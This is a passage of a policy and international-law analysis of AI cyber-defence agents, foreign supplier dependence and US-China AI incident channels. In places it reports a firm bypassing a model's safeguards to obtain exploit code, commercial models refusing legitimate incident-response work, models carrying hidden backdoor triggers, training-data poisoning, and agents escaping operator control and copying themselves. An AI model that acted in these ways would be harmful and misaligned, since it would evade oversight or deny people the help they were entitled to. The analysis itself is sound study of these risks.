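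A national response team has a better chance because it can often find out who owns a machine, and the owner is more likely to trust it than a stranger's agent. The US cybersecurity agency, CISA, can order internet providers to identify the owners of vulnerable infrastructure systems. Even so, when CISA sent 1,754 warnings in 2023 about devices open to ransomware, owners patched, protected or disconnected only 852 of the devices. Warnings work much better once an attack has started. After the attack on Kaseya's customers, the Dutch volunteers and others told owners to disconnect their servers, and the number reachable online fell from more than 2,200 to under 140 within days.

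For the other half, B could give its consent in advance. The PlugX portal is a model, since each state used it to choose which networks to clean. For a waterworks, B would have to be stricter. It might allow A's agent to block one vulnerable connection on a listed type of controller, but never to install software or restart anything. Besides requiring the call to a duty officer and the full log suggested earlier, B could exclude any plant whose owner objects. The agreement should also specify who pays if a pump stops, because A will be much more careful about what its agent does if A has to pay.

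Standing consent covers only states that trust each other, and it takes months to negotiate. It would be simpler, and more useful to many small utilities, for B's response team to go through the agent's list and send an engineer to each plant that hasn't replied.

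## The 2026 suspension of foreign access to Anthropic's models: dependence on a foreign supplier

The agent in the waterworks example entered without permission. A utility that hires a foreign agent to defend its systems has given permission, but it then relies on a service that a foreign company or government can end. In June 2026 the US government barred foreigners from two of Anthropic's models, and by that night nobody could use them. Both were general-purpose models, and no account of the episode describes a utility failing because of it. The episode is still the clearest precedent for a supplier's home government withdrawing an AI service that other countries were using.

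### The restricted release

On 7 April, Anthropic began giving selected organisations a new model, Claude Mythos Preview, to search their own software for flaws (*Project Glasswing*, 2026). Csernatoni and Pawlak explain that Anthropic did not release the model to the public because it could find and exploit unknown flaws in every major operating system and web browser. In tests by Britain's AISI, it was the first model to complete a simulated 32-step network intrusion, though it struggled against a well-protected network with active defenders.

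The first users included Apple, Google and JPMorganChase, plus about 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software, according to Fortune (2026). On 2 June Anthropic added about 150 more in over 15 countries, including power, water and healthcare organisations. In *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), Anthropic estimates that for most of these partners, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. The first partners had by then found over 10,000 serious flaws, and many were using the model to write patches as well. Anthropic declined to name the new members, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Offers Mythos Model Access to 150 Additional Groups* (2026), so outsiders can't tell which countries' utilities were relying on the model.

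### The directive of 12 June

On 9 June Anthropic released a stronger model in two versions. Fable 5 was for the public and had strong safeguards against hacking. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a few Glasswing partners.

Three days later, at 5:21 pm on a Friday, the company received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports that the letter required a licence before Anthropic could make either model available abroad or to foreigners inside the United States. The order also covered Anthropic's foreign employees. Gizmodo reports that the company had less than ninety minutes to comply. Because it could not reliably check its users' nationality in that time, it disabled both models for everyone. Its other models stayed available, so foreign Glasswing partners probably kept access to the older Mythos Preview.

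The letter gave no details of the security concern, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). An official told Axios that another company claimed to have bypassed the safeguards, and that the model had to stay locked down until the government's own security apparatus was better protected. That company was Amazon, whose researchers had prompted Fable 5 to identify several software flaws and to write code showing how to exploit one of them.

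Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says that weaker models, including the Chinese Kimi K2.7, could find the same flaws, and that every model Anthropic tested could write the same code. Anthropic was defending its own product, but if it is right, the order denied foreign attackers very little that they could not get elsewhere.

The order did not fit its stated legal basis well. According to the Harvard Law Review, the letter cited the Export Control Reform Act and a regulation on military-intelligence uses by users from certain countries, such as Russia, China and Venezuela. But the order applied to nearly all foreigners and did not say which military-intelligence use the models served. The Act lets the Commerce Department privately inform a company that it needs a licence, and Just Security says the department has done this fairly regularly to control exports of chips and chip-making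 equipment to China.

Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* describes the decision behind the suspension as the first known use of American export controls against a particular frontier model. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, considered the legal authority plausible but the facts unclear. Under Secretary Jeffrey Kessler later told Congress that the decision had not gone through an interagency review and did not need one (S&P Global (2026)). A foreign utility can hardly plan for a decision that one department can make in private and enforce the same evening.

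### How access returned

White House adviser David Sacks said the administration hoped to lift the control as soon as Anthropic had fixed the problem (InfoQ, 2026). On 26 June the government let more than 100 American organisations, including federal agencies, use Mythos 5 again (Bove, 2026, *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*). On 30 June Lutnick wrote that neither Mythos 5 nor Fable 5 needed a licence any longer (Cybersecurity News, 2026, *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*), and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day.

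Foreign customers got back a slightly different product, with a new filter that Anthropic had worked on with the US government. The filter blocks Amazon's technique in over 99 per cent of cases, but it also stops more harmless requests during ordinary programming. Anthropic also promised the government earlier access to its most capable future models. American organisations regained access to Mythos 5, the strongest defensive model, before Anthropic's foreign Glasswing partners did. The licence requirement no longer explained this difference, because it had ended while Anthropic was still coordinating with the government about giving those partners the model.

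Foreign governments mostly treated the episode as a warning. Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, blamed overreliance on certain models and said "It is never a good idea to have one option" (Axios, *The hidden risk of Trump's Anthropic crackdown*, 2026). Public figures in Britain, France and the Netherlands were among those who called access to the best models critical infrastructure (Tom's Hardware, *US pulls the 'kill-switch' on Anthropic's Fable 5 AI models*). *US embargo reignites global sovereign AI push after Anthropic models shut down* (Whitford, Patel and Newman, 2026) describes a similar debate in India.

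This movement began before the suspension order, as the EU had already launched its "tech sovereignty" initiative in early June. Brookings argues that the cut-off strengthened ambitions that already existed, partly because of distrust of the United States, and damaged Washington's programme to export American AI. France's advisory council on AI, the Conseil de l'IA et du numérique, thought the American government's approach was ironically close to China's insistence on state control.

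### How dependence forms

Suppose a water utility in country B hires a company in country A to run an AI agent that monitors the utility's network and finds and repairs flaws. Even if the agent makes the utility safer, the utility can still come to depend on the company in several ways.

To defend a network, an agent must learn its layout and weaknesses. If the model runs on the supplier's servers, some of that knowledge leaves the country. With Fable 5, Anthropic required customer data to be kept for 30 days so that it could investigate attempts to bypass the safeguards. After the suspension, it also agreed to take part in an American government clearinghouse for software vulnerabilities. Anthropic has not committed to handing over flaws found in a foreign customer's network, but a careful utility would want its contract to rule this out.

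The utility's own staff also get less practice. In her 1983 paper *Ironies of Automation*, the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge pointed out that automation takes over routine work and leaves people to handle the failures, which are the hardest part and the one they are now least prepared for. After three years of the agent dealing with every alarm, the engineers may not recognise a serious one. The utility may also have cut their jobs by then, as the Carnegie study of American infrastructure mentioned earlier predicts.

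Using a model to repair software creates more work for the model. Someone has to understand its patch before changing the same code again. This matters more if the model rewrites an old program in a safer language, one of the uses Anthropic suggests, because the engineers who knew the old program don't know the new one. Attackers' tools also improve. Anthropic expected many other companies to have models of this class within 6 to 12 months, perhaps without safeguards. A utility that scans its software only once will therefore fall behind attackers, whoever does the scanning.

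Finally, someone else can end the service, whether the supplier's government, as in June, or the supplier itself. *The Illusion of Sovereignty* (Andreichyn and Demediuk, 2026), whose second author helped lead Ukraine's cyber defence during the war, describes the country's reliance on Starlink, the satellite internet service of the American company SpaceX. Starlink kept Ukraine's forces connected after the invasion damaged the state's own networks. But in autumn 2022, troops advancing into occupied territory lost their connection, and commanders had to drive to the front to get within radio range. Andreichyn and Demediuk attribute the loss to a geographical limit that SpaceX had set. Ukraine had no formal defence contract with the company to invoke. An AI agent that runs on its developer's servers can be cut off just as suddenly.

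A supplier's home state may not fully control it either. Anthropic had a $200 million contract with the US Defense Department and still refused to lift its restrictions on fully autonomous weapons and mass domestic surveillance.

These kinds of dependence differ in how much B loses on the day the service stops. A patch already installed keeps working, but a network that an agent was guarding overnight is left unguarded. If the agent was also running the pumps, the utility needs someone who can run them by hand.

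### Legal control and practical control

Country B keeps full legal authority over the waterworks throughout. It owns the plant, its parliament can regulate the agent, and its courts can fine the supplier. But that authority won't keep the plant running overnight if nobody in B can operate it without the agent.

*AI Infrastructure Sovereignty* (Cruzes, 2026) calls these legal and operational sovereignty. Legal sovereignty covers jurisdiction, compliance and ownership. Operational sovereignty is the ability to see what a system is doing, decide what to do about it, check the decision and carry it out within local limits. Cruzes, a network engineer, writes mainly about data centres and the electricity and cables they need, but the distinction applies equally well to a pump controller. It also shows why rules that keep data inside a country offer limited protection. A European utility could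 have stored all its data in Frankfurt and still lost access to Fable 5, because the American order depended on who the user was, regardless of where the servers were.

Mohamed Shareef, a former technology minister of the Maldives, says in GovInsider's *What the OpenAI–Hugging Face breach means for governments* that a government buying an agent should find out where the agent runs, what it can reach when it fails, who can stop it, and whether the government could investigate an incident without the vendor. Local staff must be able to stop it themselves, even on a public holiday, rather than rely on a support desk in another time zone. These questions matter more in a small state, which may have one identity system, one payment network and one team responsible for both.

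### The models that refused to help Hugging Face

Shareef's question about investigating without the vendor comes from Hugging Face's experience in July 2026. To reconstruct what the intruding agents had done, its staff had to give a model the attackers' real commands and malicious code. The commercial models they tried first refused because their safeguards could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. The staff then ran the Chinese open-weight model GLM-5.2 on the company's own computers. The work took hours instead of days, and no stolen passwords or attack data were sent outside the company.

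Hugging Face was an American company asking American suppliers for help, and no government had cut it off. The models worked as their developers intended but failed when the company needed them most. Shareef concludes that a government in the same position lacks an incident response capability and has only a subscription.

Developers can partly fix this. In October 2026 Anthropic expanded a programme that gives approved security professionals three tiers of access to models with fewer blocks. An organisation that joins before an incident should get fewer refusals. But the supplier still decides who qualifies, and an American order could presumably exclude foreigners from the programme as easily as it excluded them from Fable 5.

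### Whether a cut-off can be unlawful intervention

The June order did not breach the ban on intervention. That ban requires coercion, and the United States demanded nothing from any foreign government.

Even a hostile cut-off might be lawful. In *Nicaragua*, the International Court of Justice did not regard American economic pressure as a breach of the customary rule against intervention, although the United States had stopped aid, cut Nicaragua's sugar quota by 90 per cent and imposed a trade embargo. States are generally free to stop trading with one another, and that includes trade in AI services.

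Suppose, though, that country A threatens to switch off the agent protecting B's power stations unless B changes its vote at the United Nations. B is entitled to decide its vote freely, and it may have no time to find a replacement agent. The General Assembly's 1970 declaration on friendly relations says that no state may use economic measures to coerce another in this way. B could reasonably argue that the threat is unlawful, but A would reply that it never owed B the service, and *Nicaragua* gives that reply considerable support. B's argument is stronger if A waits until B is under attack, because B must then choose between obeying and a blackout.

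The method of withdrawal may matter more than the motive. If A orders the company to stop answering requests from B, A acts only on its own territory. But ordering the company to send a command that disables software on B's own machines causes a change on B's territory without B's consent, which France would call a violation of sovereignty. A remote shutdown clause in the utility's contract would not necessarily supply that consent, since a utility cannot normally consent on behalf of the state.

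A treaty would protect B better than the customary rule. In the same *Nicaragua* judgment, the court held that the embargo broke a 1956 treaty of friendship and commerce between the two countries. A government that expects to rely on another country's agents could ask for a specific promise, such as 90 days' notice before any export control applies to infrastructure that already uses them.

### Remedies and what they cost

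**Domestic models** are the most ambitious remedy. *The AI Sovereignty Paradox* (Kurosaki, 2026) cites a count of nearly 130 initiatives that governments in more than 50 countries had started by January 2026 to build AI free of foreign control. Few are likely to produce a model that competes with the best. Training one can require hundreds of megawatts of electricity, and Cruzes notes that power grids and substations take much longer to build than computing capacity. Some regions will be able to run lighter AI tasks domestically but not train large models. Carney's advice to keep more than one option is cheaper to follow, but adding a second American supplier helps little if the same department can stop both.

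**Open weights** are cheaper still, and nobody can withdraw a model that is already on a utility's computers. In Anthropic's tests, Kimi K2.7 found the flaws that caused the alarm in June. If those results are right, a country may not need the best model for routine searches for flaws. But running a large model requires expensive hardware. Shareef says most government agencies in his region could not run the one Hugging Face used. He suggests a small, vetted model for sorting logs and a shared regional facility for harder cases.

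Kimi K2.7 and the model Hugging Face used are both Chinese, and a government may hesitate to rely on a model from a rival state for its defences. A developer or an intruder can train a model to behave normally until a particular trigger appears. The risk depends on the model's job. A model that can change pump settings could do a great deal of harm, while one that reads logs on an isolated computer can do little harm beyond giving a wrong answer.

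**Continuity contracts** would oblige the supplier to keep the service running. Andreichyn and Demediuk want companies whose systems are critical to national defence to face the same duties as traditional defence contractors, with penalties if they withdraw during active operations. This would help if a company changed its mind, but would do very little against an export control, because a supplier will obey its own government and argue that the law left it no choice. A contract is more useful for preparing for the supplier's withdrawal. It can require the supplier to document every patch, hand over the agent's logs and support a second model that the utility has already tested. Greenberg Traurig warned customers in June that even switching to another available model may require revalidation, and in a plant that could take weeks.

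**Manual fallback** is the only one of these remedies that keeps the water running on the first night. In December 2015 hackers cut power to about 225,000 customers in Ukraine. Crews restored it within hours by driving to substations and operating the switches by hand, which was possible because the switches still worked manually and the staff knew how to use them. Keeping that ability means paying staff who seem unnecessary because of the agent, and holding regular exercises with the agent switched off. Manual fallback also doesn't replace the agent's defensive work, since nobody can search millions of lines of code by hand.

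### AI sovereignty and the rule on intrusions

Kurosaki, a professor of international law at Tohoku University in Japan, argues that the wish for AI sovereignty, the ability to develop and run AI without foreign dependence or manipulation, is changing governments' interests in the older dispute over cyber sovereignty. States that spy a great deal have preferred a weak rule on cyber sovereignty, or none, but they now own models and training data that they badly want to protect from spies.

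Rules that require damage or coercion protect these assets poorly. If a foreign intelligence service copies a model's weights, the original keeps working, so the copying causes no damage under the Tallinn test. It isn't intervention on the British view either, because it doesn't force a decision on the government. Corrupting training data is even harder to fit under these tests, because the effects might not appear for months or years. Researchers showed that an attacker could have poisoned parts of major training datasets for about $60. Under the French and African Union position, by contrast, an intruder breaches sovereignty as soon as they get in.

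Kurosaki therefore expects customary law to move toward the strict view, and sees signs of this in policy. Britain calls its AI computing facilities "critical strategic assets". The United States briefly controlled exports of advanced model weights under a rule it rescinded in May 2025. The 24 signatories of Pax Silica, an American-led technology declaration, promise to protect sensitive technology from "undue access, influence, or control".

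The argument that interests have changed is convincing, but a change in law is still mostly a prediction. Neither Britain nor the United States has changed its legal position, and a government can call something a strategic asset without believing that every foreign intrusion into it is unlawful. Both can also keep indicting and sanctioning spies while spying themselves. Kurosaki answers that such measures penalize intrusions only afterwards and give allies no shared legal basis for a stronger response. That is true, but both governments have tolerated these limits for a decade.

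The strict rule would not have helped anyone in June 2026 either, because the United States only stopped a service and did nothing inside Canadian or French systems. Countries that want AI sovereignty because of the Anthropic order need different protection than those that want it because of spying.

### Whether poorer states should refuse foreign help

All these remedies cost money, and a poor country that refuses a foreign agent may have no defence at all. Its waterworks run much the same controllers as everyone else's, with the same flaws, and criminals will attack them whether or not the country has its own model. Even Andreichyn and Demediuk, who want states to reclaim control, call Starlink a lifeline in the first weeks of the war. Ukraine would have been less able to defend itself if it had refused Starlink on grounds of sovereignty.

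This argument is very strong for finding and fixing flaws. If a foreign agent repairs 500 controllers and the supplier's government cuts off access the following week, the controllers stay repaired. It is weaker for letting the agent run the plant, because the savings come from dismissing the staff who would be needed when the agent stops. A poor country could sensibly accept the repairs, insist on keeping the patches and the notes that explain them, and spend some of what it saves on an engineer who can work without the agent.

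Most poor countries have not had that choice. Anthropic's June extension reached organisations in just over 15 countries, but Anthropic thinks hundreds of thousands of organisations will probably need the most advanced tools. For a utility outside the programme, the immediate danger is that attackers will get a comparable model first.

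## The United States and China's channel for AI incidents: preventing escalation

In September 2026 the United States and China agreed to set up a channel for telling each other about AI incidents. Most of the leading AI developers are in these two countries, so either government may one day have to explain why an agent run from its territory is inside the other's power grid. If the explanation comes late or the other government doesn't believe it, an accident could escalate into a more violent or wider dispute, even if neither government wants that.

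### What the two governments have agreed

Trump and Xi decided to open an official dialogue on AI when Trump visited Beijing in May 2026. The two countries had held no such talks since May 2024. In *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*, Xiao (2026) found this remarkable given the growing number of incidents. On 20 September, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent proposed an alert system for AI incidents to Chinese officials in Manhattan, as Stanciuc (2026) reports in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*. Bessent kept the dispute over chip exports separate. The two leaders accepted the idea of an alert system during Xi's state visit a few days later.

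The text the two countries agreed on takes up three sentences in China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *China and the United States Reach Eight Deliverables and Understandings* (2026). The countries establish a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, promise another exchange in November, and agree to "establish a bilateral communication channel for AI incidents". The American version, in the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026), is almost the same but uses the term "super intelligence", the Trump administration's name for all AI.

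Neither version defines an incident. In a speech on 10 November, Bessent spoke of "serious incidents" and said the dialogue should prevent misunderstandings between the two systems, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). A week later, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* found nothing public about who would staff the channel, which incidents the governments must report, or what either should do after an alert.

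The leaders met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Afterwards, Trump mentioned joint guardrails but gave no details. Bessent told CNBC the next day that both leaders wanted humans involved in any military decision an AI makes, and that AI "should not be allowed to be autonomous for major military actions" (Faisal, 2026, *Trump and Xi Agree Humans Must Stay in Control of Military AI*). Voice of America could not find that understanding in any written statement from the talks. Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, notes that neither side has explained how the understanding would work.

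| Understanding | Is it in writing? | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| AI dialogue | Yes, from both governments | Agenda, participants, schedule after November |
| Channel for AI incidents | Yes, one sentence from each | Threshold, staff, deadline, duty to reply |
| Military memorandum on crisis communication | In China's list, as something to conclude soon | The memorandum itself |
| Humans in military AI decisions | No, only Bessent's account | Everything, including what counts as "major" |

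There is no public sign that either government has used the channel, or that it was working by early December. The governments might well keep a useful warning secret, so either could have used the channel without public knowledge.

### The record of earlier hotlines

*U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), a news report, compares the channel to the nuclear hotline between Washington and Moscow. A closer precedent is the link for cyber incidents that the United States and Russia set up in 2013. Its use in October 2016 shows that a hotline can deliver a warning without ensuring an honest response. The Obama administration used the link to warn Russia against interfering in the American election, and Russia received the message but continued to deny interfering.

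China and the United States have had trouble even reaching each other. In February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from the US defense secretary. The two countries held talks on AI in Geneva in 2024. Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* describes the delegations as mismatched, with technical experts on the American side and political and foreign policy officials on the Chinese side. The channel ended when the American presidency changed hands, according to Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*. The one concrete result of that period was an affirmation by Biden and Xi, at a meeting in Lima in November 2024, that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons.

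*Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) recommends that Washington and Beijing start communicating regularly before a crisis. That seems right, because duty officers who exchange test messages every week will know how the other side words things when a real alert arrives. With an untested phone line, each side may spend the first hours of a crisis deciding whether to use it.

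### A repair or test that looks like preparation for an attack

States break into one another's networks partly for defensive reasons, such as learning what an adversary is planning, but the state that finds an intruder can't tell why it is there and has to consider the worst reason. An intruder who wants to study or protect a power grid has to break in first, as does one who plans to cut off a city's power next year. The American scholar Ben Buchanan calls this problem the cybersecurity dilemma in his 2017 book of that name.

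American officials concluded that Volt Typhoon, the hacking campaign they blame on China, was preparing for sabotage partly because its targets, such as water and power companies, held little worth spying on. By the same reasoning, an agent that enters a foreign waterworks to repair a controller would look like a saboteur. It may look even more suspicious if it has changed the controller's software.

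The timing of an incident matters more than the technical facts. In a quiet month, a Chinese repair agent in a Californian water utility would probably lead to an angry phone call. During a confrontation over Taiwan, American officials would have to ask whether China was preparing to cut off water to a naval base, and whether to act first. A test that strays into a foreign system could cause the same alarm. When OpenAI's agent entered Australia's Medicare site during an exercise, Australia, an American ally, was ready to believe the company, but China might not have been if the site were Chinese.

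The incident channel is useful if the acting state calls before the other side finds the agent. Such a warning is evidence of good faith because a saboteur would be unlikely to give one, while the same message sent two days after discovery is only an excuse. But as the Hugging Face intrusion showed, the company may not know that it has lost control of an agent, and its government will usually know even later.

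### A wrong accusation

In 2026 intruders got into American water systems, and suspicion reasonably fell on Iran. Iran had a motive, because it was in open conflict with the United States. In November 2023, hackers whom the United States linked to Iran's Revolutionary Guards had also taken over a controller at the water authority of Aliquippa, Pennsylvania, which then ran a pumping station by hand. The group got into at least 75 such devices, many still using the factory password, in several countries.

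However, those reasons would point to Iran no matter who was responsible. If a criminal or a careless researcher ran an agent that tried factory passwords on every controller it could find, it would leave first traces much like those of the 2023 group. Tracing such an agent to its operator takes several kinds of evidence, as the Claude campaign showed, and the victim holds very little of it.

Officials have suspected the wrong culprit before. In February 1998, while the United States was preparing for possible air strikes on Iraq, someone broke into American military computers. Some of the traffic came through the Gulf, and senior officials suspected Iraq. The culprits were two teenagers in California and a young Israeli who advised them. Investigators found them within weeks, before anyone had retaliated, but the case is worrying because tensions with Iraq made the false lead so plausible.

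A channel between the United States and China would do nothing about a mistaken accusation against Iran, though it might help a little if the intruder were using a model hosted by a Chinese company, because the United States could ask China whether the company had seen anything. A third party that wanted the United States and China to fight could also try to cause a mistaken accusation between them by renting servers in one country, running the other country's model on them, and attacking a power company.

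### Failures with no attacker

Governments can also suspect an attack when systems fail for other reasons. Between 11 and 17 November 2026, the week before the Shenzhen summit, a series of failures hit Microsoft 365, JPMorgan Chase, Apple and the US National Security Agency. A network fault at the Federal Aviation Administration caused the longest nationwide grounding of flights in 25 years. *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes* (Associated Press, 2026) reported that the government and the companies had found no evidence that the failures were connected or caused by a cyberattack. Microsoft also said that AI did not cause its outage.

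AI may still have played an indirect part. AI models have found so many flaws that organisations are rushing to install patches, which can themselves cause failures. The director of national intelligence blamed such rushed patching for the National Security Agency's outage. If that is correct, even one of the world's most capable cyber agencies can disable its own systems with a patch, and governments should expect more unexplained failures in the years when agents are fixing old software fastest.

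Nobody retaliated for the outages, and officials publicly played down the idea of an attack, which is mildly encouraging. But the failures ended within days and the two presidents were about to meet, which made restraint easier. If the same failures had happened during a naval standoff, waiting for engineers to rule out an attack would have been much harder.

The United States could in principle have used the channel to ask China whether it knew anything about the outage. But asking would have revealed which systems were down and that Washington didn't know why, and a denial would have proved little. The channel is therefore better suited to admitting involvement in an incident than to investigating one.

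### Automated defences that act on each other

Suppose a bank in Shanghai and a cloud company in Virginia both let AI agents defend their networks. The bank's agent detects probes from the cloud company's servers, where a customer is running a test. If the agent may act only on the bank's own network, it blocks those servers. The cloud company's agent may detect the lost connections and block something in return. The worst likely result is that the two companies can't exchange data until someone fixes the problem.

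If the bank's agent is also allowed to act outside the bank, it breaks into the probing servers and shuts them down. The agent in Virginia now faces a real intrusion from China. It traces the intrusion to the bank and disables the machine it came from, which happens to process payments. By 9:02, before any person in either country has made a decision, each side has an accurate log of an attack by the other.

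Financial markets provide the best-known real example of automated systems amplifying each other's effects. On 6 May 2010, American share prices fell by about 9 per cent and recovered most of the loss within little more than half an hour, as trading programs reacted to one another's sales. The fall stopped after an exchange's computers automatically suspended trading in one important contract for five seconds, which gave buyers time to return.

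The comparison with automated trading is limited. Traders' programs all met on exchanges whose operators could stop trading for everyone and cancel some of the worst trades afterwards. No one can suspend the internet between two countries for five seconds or undo a power cut. There also seems to be no public example of two countries' defensive agents attacking each other. The danger depends almost entirely on whether governments and companies let their agents act on other people's computers.

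### An agent that its operator cannot recall

This section has so far assumed that someone can stop the agent once the governments understand what has happened. Rosen and Kraprayoon (2026), in the *Foreign Affairs* essay *Cyberwar's New Frontier*, worry that agents could escape their operators' control and prove impossible to shut down. They compare today's agents with the Morris worm of 1988, which reached about a tenth of the computers then on the internet even though it could only copy itself, not adapt when defenders responded. An agent that could adapt might embed itself in several industries, stay quiet for months and then delete data in all of them at once.

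A company that loses track of an agent running on its own machines, as OpenAI did, only has to find the agent and switch it off. An agent that has copied itself and a downloadable model to other people's servers is much harder to stop, because its operator cannot simply switch it off. The publicly known incidents of 2026 are mostly of the first kind. AISI, for example, could stop all of its agents, although that did not remove the accounts they had set up.

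If country A cannot recall an agent, it can at least help country B block it. To do this properly, A must reveal the security flaws the agent uses to get into computers, which A's intelligence service may have spent years and a great deal of money finding. Because A would be giving these secrets to a rival during a crisis, it will be tempted to send only a vague warning that a dangerous agent is on its way, which B may take as a threat.

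An incident channel that depends on the same networks as everyone else could fail when it is needed. Soon after the Morris worm's author realised what was happening, a friend sent out an anonymous message explaining how to stop the worm, but the worm had clogged the network so badly that the message reached few people in time.

### The evidence that cyber incidents rarely escalate

The dangers described so far are plausible scenarios. Researchers have been testing similar ones for more than a decade and have mostly found that states respond mildly to cyberattacks.

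Valeriano and Maness, in *The Dynamics of Cyber Conflict between Rival Antagonists* (2014), collected publicly known cyber incidents between hostile states from 2001 to 2011. Only 20 of the 126 pairs of rivals engaged in cyber conflict, and most of the incidents did little harm. States sometimes use cyber operations to avoid more destructive attacks. In June 2019, after Iran shot down an American drone, Trump called off air strikes, and American forces instead attacked computers that Iran used to track ships.

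War games provide similar evidence. Jacquelyn Schneider, an American political scientist, reviewed six large games that the US Naval War College held between 2011 and 2016, in which officials and specialists played out international crises. In five of the six, players launched cyberattacks only after conventional fighting had begun, and they were reluctant to answer a cyberattack with force. In a survey experiment published in 2019, Kreps and Schneider described attacks to different members of the American public, keeping the effects the same and varying only the means, such as hacking or an air strike. Respondents were much less willing to retaliate with force when the attacker had used computers.

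This evidence is good but has obvious gaps. The data on real conflicts omits secret incidents and everything after 2011. A player who orders a missile strike in a game has less at stake than a president. There are also exceptions. In May 2019 Israel bombed a building in Gaza that it said Hamas hackers were using, though the two sides were already exchanging fire that weekend.

*Hacking Nuclear Stability* (2023), by Schneider, Schechter and Shaffer, describes a war game in which 580 players, divided into teams, managed a crisis between nuclear powers. Some teams had a way to hack the enemy's nuclear command system, and some knew that their own system had a weakness. Uncertainty restrained the players, and fear of the weakness did not push teams into using nuclear weapons early. But teams that were confident in their hacking tool planned more aggressive attacks on the enemy's forces, and some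 of the worried teams wanted to delegate launch authority in advance or automate it.

### Whether agents remove the pauses

Most of these studies are about people making decisions over hours or days. In that time, an engineer may find that a failure was an accident, an ally may provide better evidence, or a minister may calm down. An agent acts in seconds and can act in many places at once. Rosen and Kraprayoon add that past attackers held back partly because getting into a system took months of skilled work, and they risked losing that access if they used it. Agents make access easier to gain, so attackers have less to lose. On this view, the restraint of the past twenty years is poor evidence of how much restraint to expect in the next ten.

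AI agents shorten the time between finding a weakness and using it, but they don't force a president to retaliate any faster. After the Hugging Face intrusion began, people still had days to work out what had happened. A government loses that time only if it has authorized a machine to respond, or if the damage is so severe that the public demands an immediate response.

There is little direct evidence of what would happen if two countries' AI agents met inside a power company's network. RAND's *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (2020) describes a war game in which American, Chinese and other forces used many autonomous weapons, and the machines' speed led to escalation the players had not intended. But that was a single game, about ships and missiles. In *Escalation Risks from Language Models* (2024), Rivera and colleagues had five AI models run eight imaginary countries, and all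 five escalated in ways that were hard to predict. Those models are now far out of date, and they were playing governments, not defending a network.

It is reasonable to expect that agents will cause many more incidents and that most will end quietly, as earlier ones did. But if the number of incidents grows a hundredfold, even a very small chance of each one escalating becomes a serious risk, and more of them will coincide with a crisis. That seems a better reason for precautions than the claim that agents have already changed how governments react.

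### A ban on autonomous attacks on essential services

Rosen and Kraprayoon propose that the United States and China ban autonomous attacks on power, water, hospitals and nuclear plants. Both countries would benefit, since both depend on old control systems they can't protect completely. A ban limited to four kinds of target is also easier to negotiate than general rules on AI weapons. The ban would go further than the Shenzhen understanding, which by Bessent's account covers only major military actions and so might not cover a secret intrusion.

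The word "autonomous" would make the ban very hard to verify. An American investigator can see that a Chinese intruder shut down a hospital, but not whether a person in China approved it. Approving a few steps, as the operators did in the Claude campaign, might be enough to avoid the ban, and an accused attacker could always produce an officer who had given that approval.

A ban on all peacetime attacks on those targets, whether by people or AI agents, would be easier to check because the victim can at least observe the attack. It would largely repeat the UN norm against damaging critical infrastructure, which states have often ignored. Neither version would stop anyone from entering a power station's network and waiting there. Washington and Beijing may both want to keep that option for a war.

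India and Pakistan signed a modest agreement in 1988 not to attack each other's nuclear installations, and it has worked. They exchange lists of the covered sites every January and have kept doing so through several armed clashes. A similar agreement between the United States and China could start with civilian nuclear plants, which are few, and add a promise to stay out of the plants' networks. A list of hospital and water networks would be far longer and would help attackers if it leaked.

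Private companies could help check compliance with either ban. In September 2015 Xi and Obama agreed that neither government would steal trade secrets by hacking for the benefit of its companies. The American security company FireEye reported the following year that successful intrusions by Chinese groups had fallen steeply. The fall had begun more than a year before the agreement, so the agreement may not have been the cause, and the United States later accused China of violating it. Still, outsiders could count intrusions, though they could not tell how many a human had approved.

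### Notification of accidents

A duty to report accidents would give the incident channel definite information to carry. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed in 1971 to tell each other immediately about any accidental or unexplained incident that might detonate a nuclear weapon. The duty did not depend on fault, which made it easier to accept.

The United States and China have no shared criteria for when an AI incident warrants notice, so one side could mistake a technical event for an attack, Christopher LaRoche argues in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, according to EconoTimes. Setting a threshold is difficult because officials would soon stop reading alerts if every agent that escaped during a company's tests led to one, while alerts limited to deaths and blackouts would come after the events they were meant to explain.

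A workable rule might require an alert when an agent run from one country has entered a system in the other without permission, and either the system is critical infrastructure or nobody has confirmed that the agent has stopped. The alert should give the addresses the agent used, the time it entered and whether it changed anything, but should not have to identify who was to blame.

The victim could check an alert fairly easily by comparing it with its own records. Unreported accidents would be harder to find. Some would come out because the affected network's owner found the agent or an employee told the press, and a government caught hiding several would lose the benefit of the doubt. A dishonest government might also report a deliberate intrusion as an accident. It could do that once or twice, but nobody would believe a sixth accident in the same power grid. A government must hear of an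 accident from its companies before it can report it, so the international duty to report would also require a domestic duty for companies to tell their government.

The Center for International Security and Strategy, the Tsinghua institute where Xiao is deputy director, warns that governments could easily misread AI-enabled cyber incidents as intentional escalation. Bessent has much the same worry, which is a good sign, but distrust may still limit what the two sides share. ThePrint reports that Washington went into the talks worried about a future Chinese model as capable as Anthropic's Mythos. Washington will not want to tell Beijing how such a model escaped.

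### Limits on automated response

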